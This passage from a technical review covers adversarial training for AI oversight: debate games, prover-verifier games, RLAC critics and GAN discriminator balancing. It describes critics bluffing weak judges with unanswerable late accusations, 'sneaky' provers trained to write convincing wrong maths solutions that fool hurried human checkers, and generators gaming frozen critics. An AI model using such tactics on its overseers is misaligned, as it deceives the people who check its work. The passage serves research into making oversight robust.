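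These features alone probably aren't enough to make a judge unreliable. The critic in the two-turn DeepMind game also spoke last and wasn't rewarded for honesty, yet the judge's MCC stayed stable for much of training. That critic had a tight word limit and a lower learning rate, and its judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems without help. So the incentives explain why a critic would try to bluff, but how often it succeeds may depend on the judge's ability and the critic's word limit.

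Turn order can also constrain the players. Kenton and colleagues gave the generator the last word in their three-turn game, and their weakened judge remained more reliable than with a critique alone. But they also changed the judge's prompt in that version, telling it to ignore who spoke last, which may have contributed to the improvement. Speaking last also gives the generator the same opportunity to make claims that nobody can answer.

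### Penalising bluffs and closing at the same time

Wells and colleagues suggest two remedies but have tested neither. The first would let the critic write what it likes but penalize it heavily whenever the generator can show that a critique is spurious.

The penalty must be large enough to deter bluffs but small enough that valid objections are still worth making. Suppose a win is worth 1, conceding is worth 0, and a bluff wins 30% of the time but incurs a penalty P in the 20% of cases where the generator exposes it. Bluffing then earns 0.3 − 0.2P on average, which is worse than conceding only if P is above 1.5. If valid objections win 80% of the time and are mistakenly penalized 10% of the time, they earn 0.8 − 0.1P, so a penalty above 8 would discourage them too. If the critic learned to bluff so well that its bluffs won and were penalized as often as valid objections, no penalty could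 discourage one without the other.

Someone also has to decide whether a critique is spurious. If the judge decides, the generator can gain by calling every objection spurious, and the judge may believe the generator for the same reasons it believed the critic. It would be safer to start with claims that a program can check, such as whether a quotation appears in the solution.

Another option is to reward the critic according to what happens when someone acts on its advice. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) does this for tasks without a checkable answer. The critic earns a reward only if it identifies a real weakness, the model it advises follows the feedback, and the revision improves on that point. An invented flaw should earn nothing, although this again depends on whoever scores the critique and the revision. The critic in that system helps the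 other model instead of opposing it, so the method would need changes before it could work in a debate.

The second remedy is for both players to write their final statements at the same time. This restricts information, because the critic can no longer tailor its closing statement to the generator's. It would not prevent the late reversal, though, because the critic could still agree at first and then make its accusations in the closing statement, when the generator could no longer answer them. A rule against new objections in the final statement would address this more directly, if the judge or a program could enforce it.

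Having the players write simultaneously also doesn't determine which speech the judge reads last. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal use simultaneous speeches, but their companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, explains that the judge always sees the critic's speech second. Randomizing the order would remove the critic's advantage of being read last.

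In the comments on the post, Elasky and colleagues also propose a reward scheme for future training that would penalize the critic less for agreeing with the solution. If the critic disagrees, one player gains and the other loses. If it agrees, neither player gains or loses unless both are wrong, in which case both lose. With rewards of +1 and −1, bluffing against a correct solution would be worthwhile only if it fooled the judge more than half the time, whereas in the game that Wells and colleagues used, any chance of fooling the judge made bluffing worthwhile. But a critic that already fools the judge most of the time would still do better by bluffing, and the scheme requires a way to detect when both players are wrong.

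### A critic that can only give probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, a design from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the critic answers only in numbers, so it can't use emotive language or invent quotations. The design's main purpose, though, is to prevent a different exploit. In older forms of debate, a dishonest player could break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that its opponent couldn't find the false one, even if it knew that one existed.

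In the newer design, the prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it disputes, and the process repeats with that subclaim. The estimator only has to give probabilities that reflect its uncertainty and doesn't have to locate the hidden flaw.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models to play this game. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about passages often several thousand words long. The two players had separate weights, but both started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model. When the debate reached a simple enough subclaim, larger commercial models voted on whether it was true.

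Training used a leader-follower scheme in which the estimator updated its weights at every iteration and the prover only at every fifth, so that the estimator could adapt to the prover's current strategy before it changed. The prover therefore had about 20 updates in a run of 100 iterations. The estimator trained on the Brier score, which is the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better, and an estimator that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The prover trained with GRPO and a KL penalty, and was rewarded for exposing the estimator's mistakes and for reaching correct answers.

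Neither player learned much. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated without clear improvement, and its accuracy stayed at around 60%. The prover's average reward remained mostly negative, and its output distribution stayed close to the original model's. In a sample debate from a later run with a 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, while the prover's subclaims drifted from the claims they were supposed to support.

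The abstract describes players that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settle into uninformative strategies. The results fit the second description better, because the prover hardly changed during training and so had not learned to exploit the estimator. Guan and Hou observe that the trained prover behaved like a fixed model that occasionally won by chance, and that a frozen prover would probably have done about as well.

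Guan and Hou argue that the failure reveals a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, not just the limits of small models, but their experiments can't establish this. Runs with 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models also failed to show steady improvement, but the largest lasted only 120 iterations, and all the debates were shallow. They had no direct measure of whether the prover was hiding flaws, and the votes on the final subclaims were noisy. They also tried only one update schedule, so they can't tell whether updating the prover every fifth iteration helped or hurt.

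Their plan for future work is more useful. They recommend making the final verdicts reliable first, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and only then training the two players together. At that stage, they suggest several estimator updates for each prover update, a lower learning rate for the prover and a stronger KL penalty. Those limits would make sense if the prover had been learning too fast, but that was not the problem here.

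### Whether the critic should learn at all

The simplest way to stop a critic from learning to exploit the judge is to freeze its weights. Arcadia Alignment found that a frozen critic might be enough, but the DeepMind team's frozen critics did no better than having no critic.

Arcadia Alignment imitated the effect of training, without training any models, by generating many responses and selecting the ones that won, a method called best-of-N. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, then read a critique and gave the probability that the solution was correct. To strengthen the critic, the researchers favoured the critiques that lowered this probability most. To strengthen the generator, they favoured the solutions that kept the highest scores after criticism. This let them strengthen one player without changing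 the other.

On the coding problems, selecting solutions with the judge alone raised the generator's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique fixed this. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead made almost no further difference on average, in coding or in the other two areas, grid puzzles and formal proofs.

Arcadia Alignment calls this result inconclusive. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, and the estimates became noisier as the selection got stricter, so they could have missed a small benefit. The effect also varied between questions, which the average doesn't show. On five of the ten coding problems, stronger selection helped by favouring critiques that identified a specific input on which the program failed. It made things worse on another problem, where even the best critiques failed to identify such an input.

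In one example, a critique led the judge to the right verdict with a wrong calculation. A program used an incorrect formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a branching network. After a weak critique failed to find a counterexample, the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique used a network with a centre and two endpoints, for which the formula gives 6, with 4 as the supposed right answer. The judge's probability fell to zero. The right answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first endpoint and then an average of four more to reach the other. Selecting for critiques like this could just as easily favour a false calculation against a correct program.

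In a follow-up comment on the post, the researcher who checked the results says that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot. Picking the most damaging critique added little, except on coding problems where the generator could also write a rebuttal. A developer with a frozen critic might therefore gain more from sampling it several times and averaging the scores than from making it more aggressive.

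The disagreement with Kenton and colleagues may come from how long the generator has to adapt. Best-of-N can only choose among solutions the original model writes, and it treats each question separately. In training, the generator can find a trick that gets past a frozen critic and then use it on every problem. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect this, and suggests that a stronger critic may become useful only after the generator has learned to exploit the ordinary one. However, the DeepMind result was preliminary, and the paper gives few details about the frozen critics. Neither group has published two full training runs that differ only in whether the critic learns.

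Whether debate helps may also depend on the critic's ability relative to the judge's. Elasky and colleagues compared debate with a baseline in which the generator defends its own solution without a critic. They tested five pairs of models, with no training, using the stronger model in each pair for the players and the weaker one as the judge. Debate improved the judge's verdicts for three pairs, by 7 to 16 points on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. In all three, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and debate had no measurable effect.

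The judges in the successful pairs also kept checking solutions themselves. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of sampled correct verdicts without a critic, but in 16% to 31% with one. There were only five pairs, and better critics always occurred with more careful judges, so the two effects cannot be separated.

In their later post, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems and reported gains for five of eight pairings. One of these gains depends heavily on the baseline. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the judge scored 0.746 after a debate, compared with 0.682 after hearing the generator defend itself and 0.750 after reading only the solution. The debate avoided the harm done by the generator's one-sided argument but did not improve on reading the solution alone.

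The post also qualifies the claim about careful judges. On the coding problems, the judge in one successful pair had a recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The questions that misled the critic were probably harder, which would explain some of the difference, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly rubber-stamping the critic's opinion. This does little harm while the critic is frozen, usually right and free to agree with a solution. But a critic trained with a reward only for rejected solutions could exploit this deference to get the judge to reject correct ones.

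## Provers and verifiers: training the adjudicator too

The judges in the debate experiments were not trained on their mistakes, so developers could protect them only by restraining the players or changing the game. The alternative is to keep training the adjudicator on errors that a player finds, as prover-verifier games do. In these games, a strong but untrusted model, the prover, tries to convince a weaker but trusted one, the verifier. The verifier decides the outcome and also learns, so it is both adjudicator and player, like the discriminator in an image generator.

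### Why the verifier should commit first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes/no questions. The prover sees a problem and sends a message, and the verifier gives a probability that the answer is yes. The verifier's loss is −log of the probability it gave to the right answer. The prover's loss is −log of the probability the verifier gave to "yes", whatever the right answer is. The two therefore cooperate when the right answer is yes and compete when it is no.

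The goal is a way of checking messages that is both complete and sound. Complete means that some prover can always convince the verifier when the answer is yes, and sound means that no prover can convince it when the answer is no.

Whether the game leads there depends on who commits first. In a Stackelberg game, a leader chooses a strategy, and a follower then chooses the best response to it. The leader takes that response into account in advance. With the verifier leading, its strategy v* and the prover's response p* satisfy:

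v* = argmin over v of L_V(v, p*(v)), where p*(v) = argmin over p of L_P(v, p)

L_V and L_P are the verifier's and prover's losses. A strategy here is a full set of weights, which determines how the model handles every problem. So even when the verifier leads by choosing its strategy first, the prover still sends its message before the verifier answers.

A verifier that moves before the prover must choose a rule that holds up against the prover's best attack. Anil and colleagues prove that the equilibria of this game are exactly the complete and sound rules, provided such a rule exists and the verifier commits before it sees the problem. A verifier that had already seen the problem could commit to the right answer and ignore the prover.

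The game fails if the prover leads. Suppose half the answers are yes. If the prover's messages reveal the truth, the verifier might learn to say yes with 99% probability when the answer is yes and 1% when it is no. The prover's average loss is then about 2.31. If the messages reveal nothing, the verifier's best strategy is to say yes with 50% probability every time, and the prover's loss is about 0.69. The prover therefore does best by sending useless messages, which Anil and colleagues call flooding the zone.

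If the prover and verifier commit at the same time, every complete and sound rule is still an equilibrium, but there are also equilibria in which the verifier ignores the prover. Anil and colleagues still trained this version, because calculating a follower's best response takes a lot of computation. They alternated between updating the two models, and in one task they updated the verifier five times for each prover update.

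In another task, the verifier had to determine the colour of a small plus sign in an image but could see only part of it, and the prover told it where to look. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and kept optimizing the prover, or the messages themselves, against it. The verifier still rejected at least 99% of false claims. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none, presumably because its training had never required it to check anything. (The captions call these figures specificity, which fits. The tables label them precision, but a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have zero precision.) Both tasks were small and designed to have a reliable check available.

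### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI applied the idea to GPT-4-family language models solving grade-school math problems. They wanted solutions that people could check easily, a property they call legibility. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to check each solution increasingly misjudged them.

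In their game, one model plays two kinds of prover, depending on the prompt. The helpful prover should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover should write incorrect ones that it accepts. A solution is role-aligned if it is correct and comes from the helpful prover, or incorrect and comes from the sneaky one. The theory places two conditions on the prover's reward r(v, q), where v is the verifier's score and q is 1 for a role-aligned solution and 0 otherwise:

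r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any scores v₁ and v₂

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

The first condition means that a role-aligned solution always earns a higher reward than a misaligned one, however convincing the misaligned one is. The second means that among role-aligned solutions, more convincing ones earn more. Without the first condition, a sneaky prover could earn a high reward by solving the problem correctly.

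Each round of training has two phases:

1. The verifier starts from its original weights and trains on solutions with known correctness, learning to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. The prover also starts from its original weights and trains by reinforcement learning against this verifier, which no longer changes. Its solutions then join the verifier's training data for the next round.

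The verifier trains on solutions from the initial model and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each. This balance prevents the verifier from doing well by accepting nearly everything, and the older solutions probably help it keep recognising old tricks. The total amount of data stays the same in each round, so a later verifier's advantage comes from what it trained on. The researchers also split the problems in half so that the verifier and prover never trained on the same ones.

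The order resembles a Stackelberg game led by the verifier, because the prover responds to a verifier that is already fixed. But this verifier is trained on past attacks, without accounting for the next one, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the rounds will end in a sound verifier.

The reward that worked best in practice violated the first condition. It compares each solution's score with the batch average and gives −1 to any solution below it. A solution above the average earns the difference if it is role-aligned and loses the difference if it isn't. A misaligned solution that scores 0.2 above average gets −0.2, while a role-aligned one just below average gets −1.

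Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that followed the theory more closely, with a fixed −2 for every misaligned solution. It worked less well, and the sneaky prover did not consistently need longer to succeed in later rounds. They hypothesise that the two provers quickly developed different styles. Since most of the helpful prover's solutions were correct and most of the sneaky prover's were incorrect, the verifier could learn to recognise the style without checking the mathematics. With this reward, a very small classifier could tell the two provers apart throughout training. With the better reward, the classifier was almost perfect by the end of the first round but close to chance throughout the last. Balancing correct and incorrect examples therefore doesn't ensure that a retrained adjudicator learns what its developers intend.

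### What retraining did to the sneaky prover

In the main experiment, the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. During the first few rounds, the sneaky prover eventually wrote incorrect solutions that scored at least as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The researchers ended a round when this happened. In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to reach that point.

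This slowdown alone does not show that the verifier improved, because the two provers share weights and may interfere with each other. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly for that reason. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate attackers that played only the sneaky role or sought only a high score, using three different rewards. These attackers also took longer to fool later verifiers. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. At a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until round 4.

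Retraining made exploits harder to find, but the tests don't rule out that some remained. Kirchner and colleagues describe their attacks as far from complete, and an attacker with more than 8,000 steps might have succeeded.

The sneaky prover's mistakes also became subtler. Late in the initial round, one solution added 45 and 90 to get 110, then subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. By round 3, a solution about painting an apartment was orderly and correct except for one division, which gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. As a result, two roommates bought four gallons of paint instead of three and paid $100 each instead of $75.

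The main study collected almost 16,000 judgments from 75 contractors, who judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, the solutions were as legible as the initial model's and much more often correct. In a flawed pilot, contractors' accuracy on sneaky solutions fell, but the ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain part of the decline. If the result holds, the method also produces a model that is increasingly good at deceiving hurried readers. The researchers suggest using that model to train critics.

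Kirchner and colleagues also tested retraining without the two roles. They rewarded the prover only for a high verifier score and continued each round until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Its correct and incorrect solutions then went into the next verifier's training data. The verifier generally became harder to exploit, but people were not significantly better at judging the solutions. The human data again come from the pilot, so they are weak evidence that legibility requires the two roles.

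### Choosing the verifier's size

Adjusting the verifier's size relative to the prover's is another way to balance the game. Kirchner and colleagues varied this relative size by four orders of magnitude.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers and poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/63 | Helpful prover improves, with similar dynamics across this range |
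| Equal | Strong provers, but poor legibility and no gain in the verifier's robustness over later rounds |

The smallest verifier may have been unable to check solutions at all. One prover trained against it answered a question about a man's age with several sentences about defining "useful concepts" and then a total of 385 dollars.

The failure with a verifier equal to the prover is more surprising, because larger verifiers were otherwise harder to exploit. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. This would explain why the verifier didn't become more robust, but not why the solutions were hard to read. An equally capable verifier could probably follow solutions that hurried people couldn't, so training put little pressure on the prover to write more simply.

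A weaker verifier helps here because the prover has to explain its solutions. The useful range may be wider than these results suggest, because the researchers tuned the mixture of old and new solutions only for the 1/1,000 verifier. They acknowledge that poor settings could have caused the failures at both extremes.

### The cost in accuracy and a separate translator

The helpful prover ended up more accurate than the initial model but less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correct answers.

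Part of the loss in accuracy may occur because the prover works out the answer in the same solution that has to convince the verifier, so pressure to write simply also restricts how it can reason. Kirchner and colleagues proposed letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to turn its work into a readable justification.

Kim and Lee built such a system. They first train a solver for accuracy and freeze it. A translator then rewrites the solver's solution in one of two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong, and make the explanation convincing. The sneaky translator receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier learns from outputs in both roles to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Completeness now requires only that the verifier accept the translation when the solver is right, so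 an inaccurate solver doesn't make the system uncheckable.

The solver and translators started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and the verifier from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On 1,024 test problems, accuracy was as follows:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained much as in Kirchner and colleagues | 22.3% |

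The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the system could hardly have lost accuracy. It is less clear whether the translations are easier to check, since Kim and Lee did no human study. They observe that the outputs became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to find convincing errors in the second round than in the first.

The comparison with the single prover probably exaggerates the benefit. That prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, whereas the translator started from a finished solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this difference could be another main cause of the gap. A fairer baseline would let the single prover think privately before writing, as both players do in the debate experiments.

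A readable translation is enough for checking the solver's answer, but it doesn't reveal how the solver reached it. The translation may be a sound argument for a result that the solver guessed.

### A critic that can only name a test

*RLAC*, short for reinforcement learning with adversarial critic (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), limits what the critic can say and lets an external validator decide whether the critic is right. The generator writes short biographies or computer programs, which must meet many requirements at once. An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 separate facts, and a program may have to handle an unlimited number of inputs.

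The critic names one requirement that it expects the output to fail, and the validator checks only that one. If the output fails, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise, the generator earns 1 and the critic 0. Let R(s, a, c) be 1 if output a for prompt s meets requirement c, and 0 if it doesn't. An output is fully correct only if the smallest R over all its requirements is 1, so the training objective is:

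max over generators, min over critics, of the average of R(s, a, c)

The critic's job is to find the worst requirement, so that nobody has to check them all. If a program fails on one of 100 possible inputs, a random test exposes the bug 1% of the time, while a perfect critic would expose it every time.

An earlier version, *RLAC* (2025), describes how the validator deals with false accusations. For a biography, the critic gives a sentence number and the suspect claim in at most eight words. The validator first confirms that the sentence makes this claim, then checks the claim against Wikipedia. For a program, the critic supplies a test input but not the expected output. The validator runs the program and a reference solution on that input and compares the results.

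These rules make it hard for the critic to bluff. An invented quotation could fool the weakened judge in the word-limit study, but here it fails the first check, and a false accusation against a real sentence should fail the second. Neither check uses the short reason the critic writes for its choice, so emphatic language there doesn't help it.

With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and eight-sentence biographies, the results were:

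| Training | FactScore | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Facts checked in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.653 | 22.5 | 12.0 | – |
| Fixed reward model | 0.723 | 23.3 | 8.9 | – |
| Checking every fact | 0.867 | 25.1 | 3.8 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 0.889 | 24.3 | 3.0 | 76,800 |

FactScore is the share of a biography's facts that are correct. RLAC had a small advantage over checking every fact, and its biographies contained slightly fewer correct facts, but it needed less than a fifth of the checks.

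Across several programming benchmarks, RLAC raised one model's average score from 50.8 to 53.2 and another's from 55.1 to 56.6. Ordinary training on test results reached 52.3 and 55.9. RLAC ran 192,000 tests and ordinary training ran 7.86 million, but much of this difference comes from RLAC's use of 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000. Per problem, RLAC ran roughly 96 tests and ordinary training ran roughly 360.

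Wu and colleagues also tested the method without a reliable validator or a learning critic. When they replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the smaller Qwen3 model's FactScore fell to 0.607, slightly below the untrained model's 0.619. This shows that the verdicts matter, but it doesn't show how many errors the method can tolerate.

The generator reached a FactScore of 0.825 with a frozen critic, slightly higher than the 0.817 it reached with a learning critic. Wu and colleagues argue that the higher score is misleading because the generator achieved it by stating fewer facts. It produced 17.8 correct and 3.8 incorrect facts per biography, compared with 21.6 and 4.8 with a learning critic. The generator also learned to evade the frozen critic, whose accusations failed about 81% of the time after training, compared with about 60% for the learning critic.

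In programming, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%. The generator scored 92.1% on the HumanEval benchmark with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the learning one, a difference of only two of the benchmark's 164 problems.

Frozen critics did not help in the debate training of Kenton and colleagues, but in RLAC a frozen critic prevented most of the incorrect facts. The validator may explain the difference. A generator can evade a fixed critic in either setting, but in RLAC it can't also win by persuading the adjudicator that a false claim is true.

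RLAC still leaves some room for exploitation. The generator can write less or stick to safe statements, since the reward doesn't measure how informative a biography is. In programming, the reference solutions come from another language model and are about 99.7% accurate, and a crash also counts as a failure. A critic could therefore learn to look for inputs on which the reference solution is wrong, or unusual inputs that the problem wasn't meant to cover. Wu and colleagues don't report either behaviour.

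### Labels and validators

A debate with a frozen judge can use problems whose answers nobody knows, but the designs in this section need a source of truth besides the judge. Kirchner and colleagues use known answers both to train the verifier and to decide whether a solution is role-aligned. Kim and Lee use them to train the verifier and also give them to the sneaky translator. RLAC needs no answer key for the whole task, but it needs Wikipedia or a working reference program to check individual points.

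A developer who knows the correct answer to every training problem could train on correctness alone. The prover-verifier game is worth the extra work if the solutions also have to be readable, or if the trained verifier and the readable style transfer to problems without known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope for this transfer, but they trained on only one dataset and did not test it.

RLAC has a different advantage, which is that it suits the many tasks that have no single correct output but contain points a tool can check. It would be much less useful for judging whether a research plan is promising, because a tool may not be able to test the critic's best objection.

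Kirchner and colleagues suggest that when labels are missing, a verifier might learn from indirect signals, such as whether several solutions to a problem agree. A prover could exploit that signal by making the same convincing mistake in every solution.

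## Image generators: holding back the discriminator

Developers of image generators faced the balancing problem years before anyone trained language models to debate. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, one network generates images and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. Like the verifier in a prover-verifier game, the discriminator both judges and competes. It often causes trouble by becoming so accurate that the generator can't learn from it, whereas a debate judge usually fails because it is too easy to fool.

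### The objective and the vanishing gradient

The generator G turns random noise z into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and gives the probability that it is real. The two players compete over a single quantity:

min over G, max over D, of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image and E stands for an average. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is D*(x) = P_r(x) / (P_r(x) + P_g(x)), where P_r and P_g are the image's probabilities under the real data and the generator. If an image is three times as likely to come from the generator as from the real data, D*(x) is 0.25, meaning a 25% chance that the image is real. When the generator matches the data perfectly, D* is 0.5 everywhere and the objective equals −2 log 2, or about −1.39.

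The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that the game converges to this equilibrium if training can change both players' strategies directly. In practice, training instead changes the weights of two neural networks. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the classical conditions for convergence do not hold in this case.

Because the discriminator is a neural network, the training algorithm can calculate how the discriminator's output would change if each pixel of a generated image changed slightly, and adjust the generator accordingly. But if the discriminator gives the image a near-zero probability of being real, and would still do so after any small change, the algorithm can't calculate which way to adjust the generator, much as when a language model loses all eight games in a group.

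Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, prove that this is likely to happen. A generator usually builds its images from far fewer random numbers than there are pixels, so they occupy only a thin surface in the space of all possible images. Real images seem to do so too. Two such surfaces almost never coincide over any stretch, so a perfect discriminator exists, and its output is flat almost everywhere on both. If the actual discriminator differs from the perfect one by less than ε, in both its values and its slopes, the size of the generator's gradient is less than

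M × ε / (1 − ε)

where M bounds how strongly the generated images respond to the generator's weights. With ε = 0.1 the limit is 0.11M, and with ε = 0.001 it is about 0.001M.

Arjovsky and Bottou also measured the effect. They trained a standard image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator against it. The discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 iterations, even against the best generator, whose images looked very good. Within 4,000 iterations, the generator's gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude.

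The original objective measures how far the generated images are from the real ones only if the discriminator is close to optimal, but a nearly optimal discriminator gives the generator almost no gradient. Developers therefore have to decide how much to train the discriminator before each generator update, and too little or too much training does harm.

### Changing the generator's reward

An early remedy changed the generator's reward from −log(1 − D) to log D and left the discriminator unchanged. Both rewards rise as an image becomes more convincing, but at different rates. If the discriminator calculates a raw score s and converts it into a probability, D = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), the slope of the original reward with respect to s is D, and the slope of the new one is 1 − D.

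| Probability of being real, D | Slope of original reward | Slope of new reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The new reward, called the non-saturating loss, gives the generator the strongest training signal when it is losing. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the generator's gain no longer equals the discriminator's loss.

The change doesn't fully solve the problem, because the raw score can respond erratically to changes in the image. Arjovsky and Bottou found that, with the new reward, the gradients grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and the resulting updates made the images worse. They also show that, when the discriminator is optimal, one part of what the generator minimises heavily penalises images that look fake but hardly penalises leaving out whole kinds of image. This helps to explain mode collapse,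 in which a generator produces a few convincing images over and over. Another part has the wrong sign and pushes the generated images away from the real ones.

### Why the players can circle each other

Even with healthy gradients, two players that learn at the same time can fail to settle. The simplest example is the game f(x, y) = xy, in which one player chooses x to make f small and the other chooses y to make it large. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. In simultaneous gradient descent-ascent, each player takes a step of size h based on the other's current position:

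new x = x − h × y

new y = y + h × x

Starting from x = 1 and y = 0 with h = 0.5, the first four steps are:

| Step | x | y | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 1.375 | 1.40 |
| 4 | −0.438 | 1.500 | 1.56 |

The players spiral outwards. Every step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + h², so a smaller step slows the spiral but can't reverse it. With h = 0.1, one full loop takes about 63 steps and increases the distance from the equilibrium by 37%. With h = 0.01, a loop takes about 628 steps and adds only 3%. If the players take turns instead, with y responding to the new x, they circle the equilibrium without drifting away or converging.

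A lower learning rate for both players, such as the one Kenton and colleagues used in debate training, may therefore make a game more stable without making it converge. Neither player dominates in this case, and each is ahead for about half of a full cycle, so the average result would look balanced.

### Limiting how steep the discriminator can be

Wasserstein GANs replace the discriminator's probability with an unbounded score and limit how fast that score can change. The objective becomes

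min over G, max over D, of E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))]

where D must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the scores of two images can differ by no more than the distance between them. With the best such discriminator, the objective equals the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn the generated distribution into the real one, counted as probability mass times the distance it moves.

Suppose the real data consist of one point at 0 on a line, and the generator always produces the point θ. A perfect ordinary discriminator separates the two points whether θ is 5 or 0.001, so the original objective doesn't show whether the generator is getting closer. The Wasserstein distance is |θ|, which falls as θ approaches 0, and its slope has the same size however far away the generator is.

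The first Wasserstein GANs enforced the limit by clipping every weight of the discriminator to a small range. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, showed that clipping pushed most weights to the two ends of the range and produced discriminators that were too simple. In a 12-layer network, the gradients also grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer at every clipping range they tried. They replaced clipping with a gradient penalty:

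penalty = λ × (slope − 1)², with λ = 10

The slope is the length of the gradient of the discriminator's score with respect to the image. The algorithm measures it at random points on straight lines between real and generated images, because it can't check every possible image. A slope of 1.1 adds a penalty of 0.1, and a slope of 1.5 adds a penalty of 2.5.

A slope of 0.5 also adds a penalty of 2.5, although a 1-Lipschitz function is allowed to be that flat. Gulrajani and colleagues found this two-sided penalty slightly better in early tests than penalising only slopes above 1. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) uses the one-sided version instead and reports that training then depends less on the choice of λ. Another successful version pulls the slope at real images towards 0. According to *Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective* (2019), the theory of why such penalties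 help was still incomplete.

The evidence that the penalty works is stronger. Gulrajani and colleagues trained each of 200 random network designs twice, once with the standard objective and once with the penalised one. They counted a run as successful if its inception score, a measure of image quality and variety, exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 5, only the penalised version succeeded on 147 designs, both succeeded on 42, and both failed on 11. The standard version never succeeded where the penalised one failed. The researchers chose the range of designs to show where their method works, so the proportions may differ for other designs.

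The penalty restricts how steep the discriminator is but not how much it learns. The algorithm updates the discriminator five times for each generator update. With the original objective, training the discriminator this much could leave the generator without a gradient. With this method, more training brings the discriminator's score closer to the Wasserstein distance, which gives the generator better guidance. In other adversarial games, developers may also be able to let the stronger player train freely if they can restrict the property that makes its wins uninformative.

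### Separate learning rates

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, give each player its own learning rate. They prove that if the generator changes slowly enough for the discriminator to keep up, training converges to a local equilibrium, where neither player can improve by making a small change alone. The proof assumes that the discriminator would settle on a best response to any fixed generator, and that the generator's learning rate becomes negligible relative to the discriminator's.

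To compare image quality, they introduced the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of real and generated images inside a trained image classifier. Lower is better. Some of their results were:

| Model and images | Discriminator rate | Generator rate | FID | FID with equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, faces | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
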